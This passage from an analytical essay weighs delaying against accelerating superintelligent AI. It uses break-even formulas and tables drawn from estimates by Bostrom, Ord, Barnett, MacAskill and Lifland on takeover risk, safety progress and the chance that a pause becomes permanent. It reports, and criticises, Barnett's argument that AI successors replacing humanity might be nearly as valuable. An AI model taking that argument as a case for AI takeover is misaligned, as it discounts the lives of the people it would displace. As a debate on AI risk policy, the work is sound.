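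Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree, and guesses that most people offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse would think the question absurd.

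Kulveit had raised a related worry, that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in charge of the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. This defends the calculation but does not answer Häggström's point. A heart patient risks one life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everybody's, and a favorable average does not give it permission to risk the lives of people who would have refused.

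Another participant found the premise indefensible, arguing that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality, and people alive today would probably never have existed. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible outlook and so is worth working out. The participant added that societies luckily do not make decisions this way. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they weighed all possible generations equally. For example, they spend far more on amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts to their successors.

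He is probably right about governments, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. A voter who cares a hundred times more about living people than about future ones might still be horrified by a policy that risked human extinction. The evidence on this is mixed. A participant who sided with Bostrom cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the plainest terms did not rate it as uniquely bad.

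Kulveit and Häggström both expect readers to treat the paper as general support for acceleration, despite its stated limits. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The paper says that it does not recommend any policy, but its most memorable lines, such as the comparison with surgery, omit the condition that only existing people count.

### Whether faster progress helps future generations

An accelerationist who cares about future generations might try to avoid this argument by reasoning that, if life keeps getting better, bringing all progress forward by a year makes every later year better too. Toby Ord identifies a gap in this reasoning in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

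Humanity will end at some point, and the benefit of faster progress depends on what ends it. If science, wealth, institutions and moral standards all jumped ahead by one year, people would skip a year at today's quality of life. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, humanity would gain an extra year at the final quality of life, which could be far higher. But if humanity ends because of something it eventually invents, the invention would also arrive a year sooner, so the future would be one year shorter, with no extra year at the end. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

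If *q*₀ is the quality of life this year and *q*₁ is the quality in humanity's last year, advancing all progress by a year gains *q*₁ − *q*₀ when the end date is fixed and loses *q*₀ when the end also comes a year earlier. Ord does not say which is more likely. If the last year would be ten times as good as this one, the possible gain is nine times the possible loss. Faster progress is then a good bet unless the end date is more than nine times as likely to move as to stay fixed.

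*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing whole futures. A humanity that lasts until an outside event ends it has probably spread further and governed itself better than one that destroys itself, so more value is at stake in the futures where faster progress helps. The post notes that the argument could fail if self-destruction is much more likely, and that faster progress may itself make people more careless.

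These gains and losses are small in any case. A one-year shift is worth at most about one year of the future. If humanity could last a million years at a high quality of life, changing extinction risk by 0.0001 percentage points would matter as much. AI also does not speed up all progress equally. Whether dangerous abilities or the institutions that control them advance faster matters far more to future generations than when progress arrives.

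Discounting would restore the simple argument for speed, because the benefits would come sooner and an earlier end would matter less. Ord finds that troubling, since it justifies progress only by neglecting the people who would bear the loss. But he says his argument does not count against the claim that progress is better than stasis. Someone can accept his whole argument and still think permanent stagnation would be a disaster, though they can't conclude from this that going faster must be good.

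### Whether AI successors would count

The usual case for delay on behalf of future generations assumes that an AI takeover would destroy nearly everything of value. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who doubts that a pause would be worthwhile, argues that this assumption is not strictly utilitarian and relies on a preference for the human species. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave the universe empty, but an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilization across many galaxies, full of minds whose lives could go well or badly. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, whatever their species, has no automatic reason to prefer a human civilization to that one.

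He allows that utilitarians could also defend delay by arguing that AI minds will not be conscious, or that a misaligned AI would cause enormous suffering. But he objects that people who favor delay rarely make those arguments, and that many of them believe AI could be conscious.

Barnett thinks the choice depends mainly on how it affects people alive today if AI successors might matter as much as human descendants. He supposes that the risk of catastrophe is 2% and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, about 8% of the world's population, would die during the pause, while everyone's risk of being killed by AI would fall by one percentage point. A critic agreed that a pause fails this test if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction. The calculation also assumes that AI would have prevented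 all those deaths from the day it arrived.

Other critics rejected the comparison between human and AI descendants. One called it a very strong claim to make without evidence and said Barnett was shifting the burden of proof. Barnett replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, because an AI civilization could also turn out to be better than a human one. But that doesn't make the two equally valuable on average. If there is a real chance that AI minds feel nothing, an AI civilization has a lower expected value unless the conscious AIs would have much better lives than people do.

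Another reply is that people's descendants would share many of their values, while an AI that took over by force might share almost none. Barnett answers that every generation dies and gives way to another with different values. The parallel is weak, because parents raise their children and usually want them to take over. Still, he is right that this reply appeals to the values people happen to hold rather than to impartial welfare. One critic accepted this and said he simply cares whether human civilization continues.

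How much the disagreement matters depends on *v*, the expected value of an AI civilization as a share of the value of the human future it would replace. A takeover eliminates 1 − *v* of the future's expected value, so *p*₀ in the impersonal formula becomes *p*₀ × (1 − *v*). The table applies this to the earlier example, with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1%.

| Value of an AI civilization (human future = 1) | Best delay |
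|---|---|
| 0 | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 22 years |
| 0.9 | 7 years |
| 0.95 | 7 months |

If AI successors are worth half as much as human ones, the best delay is only about a quarter shorter, because a takeover would still destroy far more value than a few years of background risk would. Delay stops being worthwhile only if the AI civilization would be worth more than about 95% as much as ours. Barnett's argument therefore works only if AI lives would be almost as valuable as human lives on average, after allowing for the chances that the AI is not conscious or that it creates a great deal of suffering.

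## How the opposing conclusions follow from different numbers

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival can put all these quantities into one comparison. Delaying AI by *d* years helps if

*p* × (1 − exp(−*rd*)) > *hd* + *sX*

where *X* is the chance that a long stagnation ends in an existential catastrophe. The left side is the AI risk that safety work removes during the delay. On the right, *hd* is the background risk that builds up in the meantime, and *sX* is the danger from a higher chance of stagnation. Solving for *s* gives the most stagnation risk that a worthwhile delay can add:

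*s* < [*p* × (1 − exp(−*rd*)) − *hd*] ÷ *X*

The break-even figures and best delays below are new calculations from published or illustrative values. Neither MacAskill nor Lifland made this comparison, and the people who supplied the values might not accept the results.

### Break-even for a five-year delay

Suppose AI arrives five years later, *r* is 10% and *h* is 0.1% a year. Safety work then removes 39% of the AI risk, while half a percentage point of background risk builds up.

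In 2022 MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at 3%, and his illustration of how long stagnation might last gives an *X* of 26%. With these numbers, the delay removes 1.2 points of AI risk, or 0.7 after subtracting the background risk, so it helps only if it adds less than about 2.6 points to the chance of stagnation. Lifland put the takeover risk at 35%, and treating his mean stagnation length of 600 years as fixed gives an *X* of 45%. With his numbers, the limit rises to about 29 points.

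Both takeover estimates cover the whole century. The estimates that assume advanced AI arrives, 9% for MacAskill and 44% for Lifland, are closer to *p*. The last three columns of the table show the limit on *s* in percentage points.

| Estimates | *p* | *X* | *r* = 1% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, whole century | 3% | 26% | none | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| MacAskill, if AI arrives | 9% | 26% | none | 5.7 | 12 |
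| Lifland, whole century | 35% | 45% | 2.7 | 16 | 29 |
| Lifland, if AI arrives | 44% | 45% | 3.6 | 20 | 37 |

"None" means the delay does harm even if it adds no risk of stagnation, because background risk builds up faster than safety work reduces the AI risk.

At an *r* of 10%, Lifland's and MacAskill's limits differ elevenfold on the century estimates but only threefold if AI arrives. The rate of safety progress, *r*, matters about as much as the disagreement between them. If it falls from 10% to 1%, Lifland's limit drops from 29 points to 2.7, almost the same as MacAskill's at 10%. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can therefore reject delay if they expect little safety progress in the extra time.

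The same holds for higher estimates of the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. With Lifland's *X* and an *r* of 1%, the limit would still be only about 4 points. Irving is less pessimistic than that about safety work. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with him, he thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but lack compelling evidence.

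A worldwide treaty might plausibly add 2.6 points to the chance of stagnation, but a single company's pause almost certainly would not. MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation in a world without advanced AI at 52%, so a delay would need a 5% chance of becoming permanent to add that much. Lifland puts it at 25%, so on his numbers a delay could add at most 25 points, which is below his limit of 29. If a permanent ban instead made stagnation certain in the long run, the highest acceptable chance of permanence would be 2.6% for MacAskill and 29% for Lifland.

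The comparison is approximate, partly because it adds up risks although humanity can die out only once. Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger raises Lifland's century limits to 38 points at an *r* of 10% and 4.6 points at 1%, and hardly changes MacAskill's. Adding the risks therefore overstates the case against delay when AI risk is high. The comparison also favors speed by assuming that a successful launch ends background risk, and by attributing to stagnation some catastrophes that a growing civilization would have suffered anyway.

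Other omissions favor delay. The formula leaves out deaths and lost income during the wait, and it counts permanent stagnation that kills nobody as harmless.

### When each year of delay could make it permanent

The inequality uses one value of *s* for the whole delay. But the chance of the delay becoming permanent may grow with time, as an anti-AI movement gains strength or an enforcement agency gets used to its powers. The table therefore adds a yearly chance of permanence to *h* in the formula for the best impersonal delay, again treating permanent stagnation as equal to extinction. The AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1%.

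| Yearly chance of permanence | Best delay | Chance of permanence over that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 years | 0 |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 2% |
| 0.5% | 12 years | 6% |
| 1% | 7 years | 7% |
| 2% | 1.8 years | 3% |
| 2.6% | none | 0 |

A 1% yearly chance would add up to about 25% over 29 years, which is more than the AI risk the delay was meant to remove. If a failed pause led only to a stagnation with MacAskill's 26% chance of catastrophe, the 1% would amount to a 0.26% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the best delay would be 17 years.

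A danger that arises only once doesn't change the best length of delay. Suppose a treaty either becomes permanent as soon as governments sign it or never does. The best delay is still 29 years, because waiting longer doesn't add to that danger, and the treaty is better than an immediate launch as long as the chance of permanence is below about 17%. So advocates of a long delay have good reason to look for a treaty in which the danger doesn't grow each year.

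In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless governments reauthorize them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years. His modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on definitive agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that.

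Intelsat also shows the limits of expiry dates, since its members replaced the temporary arrangement with a lasting one. An expiry date makes governments decide again, but the fears and interests that produced a ban could lead them to renew it. An expiry date would help most against a ban that survives only because nobody bothers to repeal it.

### What Lifland and MacAskill concluded about speed

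In his 2022 review, Lifland concluded that speeding up AI was bad and that contributing to technological progress in general was roughly neutral. MacAskill wanted to keep "the engine of technological progress" running but was undecided about AI.

Each conclusion fits the numbers behind it. With Lifland's numbers, almost no plausible risk of stagnation could outweigh five years of reasonably productive safety work. With MacAskill's, the risk may or may not justify faster development, depending on whether safety research is slow and whether a delay has a few percent chance of becoming permanent.

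MacAskill's views on AI have since changed a good deal. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very rapidly by automating AI research. A century of technological change might then happen within a decade, while people and institutions would still need as long as ever to make decisions. He recommended slowing the explosion down, and said that economic growth of about 10% a year seemed a good rate.

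Growth of 10% a year is several times faster than today's, so this kind of slowing is far from stagnation. The same is true of the slowdown that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in a July 2026 interview. Introducing the interview, Rodriguez and Cox write that his slowdown would still feel faster than any period in human history, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such plans could cause a long stagnation only if the controls stayed in place and became much stricter than intended.

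MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought explains how a slowdown might work. Rival countries would be tempted to break an agreement, and laws against faster software progress would be hard to enforce. But he thinks political leaders, including those of the United States and China, would be reluctant to risk their positions on an economy that doubles every six months. Each side would also probably find out if the other sped up, which would make cooperation easier to maintain. A country with a secure lead could slow down alone, for example by keeping people involved in research decisions.

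In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill suggested that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once an expert panel judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention on AI, new weapons and the use of space, and the convention could extend the pause if it needed more time. A commenter objected that the panel might declare an explosion too early, or that everyone might wait for one that never came. MacAskill described the note as work in progress that he did not plan to pursue.

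A month's pause would lower a 20% risk by about 1.9 percentage points at Bostrom's fastest rate of safety progress, but by only 0.2 points at a rate (*r*) of 10%. The lower figure may be the better guide, because MacAskill wants the pause to begin before there is a serious risk of takeover. The main benefit of the pause would be the agreements governments reached during it.

Even so, after Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, he wrote that he leaned toward seeing faster progress now as mildly good, though he kept changing his mind about the present pace. One reason was that an earlier intelligence explosion would have fewer chips available and so would be more gradual. Another was that society would notice the danger earlier. He put the risk of AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10%. His position now resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and slow down near the end, although he reached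 it by considering the long-term future rather than people alive today.

MacAskill (2025) also gives a reason to distrust any comparison based on survival alone. In *Better Futures*, he puts the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century above 80%, but expects that even if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as it could be. Suppose a five-year delay raised the chance of survival from 80% to 87%. That advantage would disappear if the delay also lowered the value of a surviving future from 10% of the best possible to about 9%. A pause that led to a global police state could easily do that much damage, while one that gave democracies time to prepare could do more good by improving the future than by making survival more likely.

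### Acceleration, a short late pause or a long delay

Several combinations of numbers favor acceleration. Someone who puts *p* at 5% and expects it to fall by only 1% a year should launch at once even on the impersonal view, because a year of waiting removes 0.05 points of AI risk and adds twice that much background risk. Someone who expects a 20% risk to fall by 10% a year should also launch at once if each year of delay has more than about a 2.5% chance of becoming permanent. This roughly quantifies Thiel's worry about regulation. On the person-affecting view, a 5% risk falling by 10% a year is also worth taking immediately, even with no risk of stagnation.

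A short late pause is best when safety work slows sharply after an early burst and waiting does moderate harm. In Bostrom's phases, the slowdown comes 1.3 years after an AGI system is ready, and the next year of work removes only half a percentage point from a risk that started at 20%. On the impersonal view, that reduction is still worth waiting for if the only danger is a background risk of 0.1% a year, and the best delay is about 33 years. But if each year also has more than a 0.5% chance of making the pause permanent, the best delay falls to 1.3 years. Bostrom recommended the same delay for the sake of existing people, so someone who cares about all future generations can agree with him on its length because they fear a permanent ban.

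Bostrom describes one form such a pause could take if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the time available for alignment research still matters even if AI systems do most of it.

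Justifying a long delay requires steady safety progress and little danger from waiting, and usually the impersonal view as well. With those views, even a 20% risk of doom is enough to justify a 29-year delay in the basic example.

Each row of the next table shows one change that is enough to move a person from one position to another. Background risk is 0.1% a year in the rows that count all generations.

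| Starting view | Single change | Best delay before | Best delay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk falling 1% a year, all generations count | Risk falls 10% a year | none | 16 years |
| 20% risk falling 10% a year, all generations count | 3% yearly chance of permanence | 29 years | none |
| 20% risk falling 10% a year, all generations count | Only existing people count | 29 years | 8 months |
| 20% risk falling 10% a year, only existing people count | Medicine cuts the death rate by nine-tenths | 8 months | 24 years |
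| 20% risk in Bostrom's phases, all generations count, 1% yearly chance of permanence | No chance of permanence | 1.3 years | 33 years |

The medical example follows an argument by Bostrom. If effective treatments for ageing were coming anyway, most people alive today could wait for much safer AI without dying of old age first. Faster progress in medicine without superintelligence would therefore weaken the strongest person-affecting reason for hurrying.

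The table gives the best length for a delay, assuming people can arrange one. This assumption seriously limits its use for comparing an early pause with a late one. Supporters of a late pause say that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before it reaches human level and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Michael Dickens replies in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that a pause would be harder to arrange by then.

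His objection can be tested with the same numbers. A five-year pause starting now, at an *r* of 10%, would raise the chance of survival by about 7.4 points for a risk of 20%. A late pause of 1.3 years in Bostrom's phases would raise it by about 9.4 points. If only one of the two is possible, the late pause is better only if it is at least four-fifths as likely to happen as the early one. Governments might be more frightened by then and more willing to act, but the companies would also have more to lose by stopping, so it is far from obvious that the late pause would be likely enough.

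### Inputs that depend on each other

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter, but some of them depend on the same facts. The background risk *h*, for example, affects both the danger of waiting and the danger of a long stagnation. If *h* is 0.1% a year, MacAskill's century estimates give a limit of 2.6 percentage points on added stagnation risk. If it is 0.008%, his *X* falls from 26% to 7%, and the limit rises to about 17 points. So an accelerationist who stresses the danger of stagnation is assuming a fairly high background risk. A prioritizer who thinks almost all existential risk comes from AI is consistent in worrying less about stagnation.

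AI timelines link the two main risks, because early transformative AI makes takeover more likely and stagnation less likely. Lifland wrote that timelines accounted for about half of his skepticism about stagnation. It would therefore be a mistake to combine MacAskill's 35% chance of stagnation with Lifland's 35% chance of takeover without checking that they fit together. If both were right, transformative AI would have at most a 65% chance of arriving, and takeover would have to follow in at least 54% of the cases where it did, which is higher than either man's estimates imply.

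The size of AI risk and the rate of safety progress may also be linked, because if alignment is very hard, AI is more dangerous and safety research is slower. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, one in which *p* is 50% and *r* is 1%, and another in which *p* is 5% and *r* is 20%. A five-year delay for safety work would remove 2.4 percentage points of risk in the first case and 3.2 in the second, for an average of 2.8. Averaging the inputs first gives a *p* of 27.5% and an *r* of 10.5%, and with those values the delay would remove 11 points. That estimate is about four times too high because it combines high risk with fast safety progress, and the two rarely occur together.

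Compliance and permanence are also linked, because the ban that best stops rivals from catching up is the one most likely to become permanent. Advocates of delay who assume perfect compliance and no risk of permanence have to explain what institution would achieve both. Critics who say that a treaty would be impossible to enforce, and also that it would stop AI for centuries, have to explain how an unenforceable treaty could do that.

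### How far to trust invented numbers

Most of these inputs are judgments, and exact arithmetic can make them look more certain than they are. At an *r* of 10%, Lifland's range of 10% to 90% for AI takeover puts his limit on added stagnation risk anywhere from 8 to 77 points. In his review, he first estimated the chance of takeover at 40%, then corrected it to 35% after finding that he had multiplied his six probabilities wrongly. In an early draft, he gave stagnation 25 times less weight than MacAskill did, but he changed this to about ten times less after discussion with reviewers.

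A commenter on the review objected that publishing such guesses leads people to anchor on them and stop thinking for themselves. His example was Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, which he thought people relied on too much. Lifland agreed about the danger but didn't want forecasters to publish fewer numbers. He wanted them to explain how easily their estimates could change, point out how much reasonable people disagree, and ask readers not to cite the shakiest figures. He also noted that he had at first missed MacAskill's view on AI timelines because it appeared only indirectly in an endnote, which made it harder to find where the two of them disagreed.

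Break-even values are less vulnerable to this problem than best estimates because they show what someone would have to believe to reach each conclusion. Nobody knows the chance that a five-year pause becomes permanent, but someone with MacAskill's 2022 views needs to decide only whether it is above or below about 5%. Gan's productivity thresholds for safety research can be used the same way.

Even a break-even value can be misleading when the alternatives are close. In the basic impersonal example, humanity's chance of survival differs by only about 4 percentage points between delays of 11 and 29 years, so a small error in *h* or *r* could reverse their ranking. The gap between an 11-year delay and an immediate launch is 13 points, and reversing that ranking would take a much larger error.
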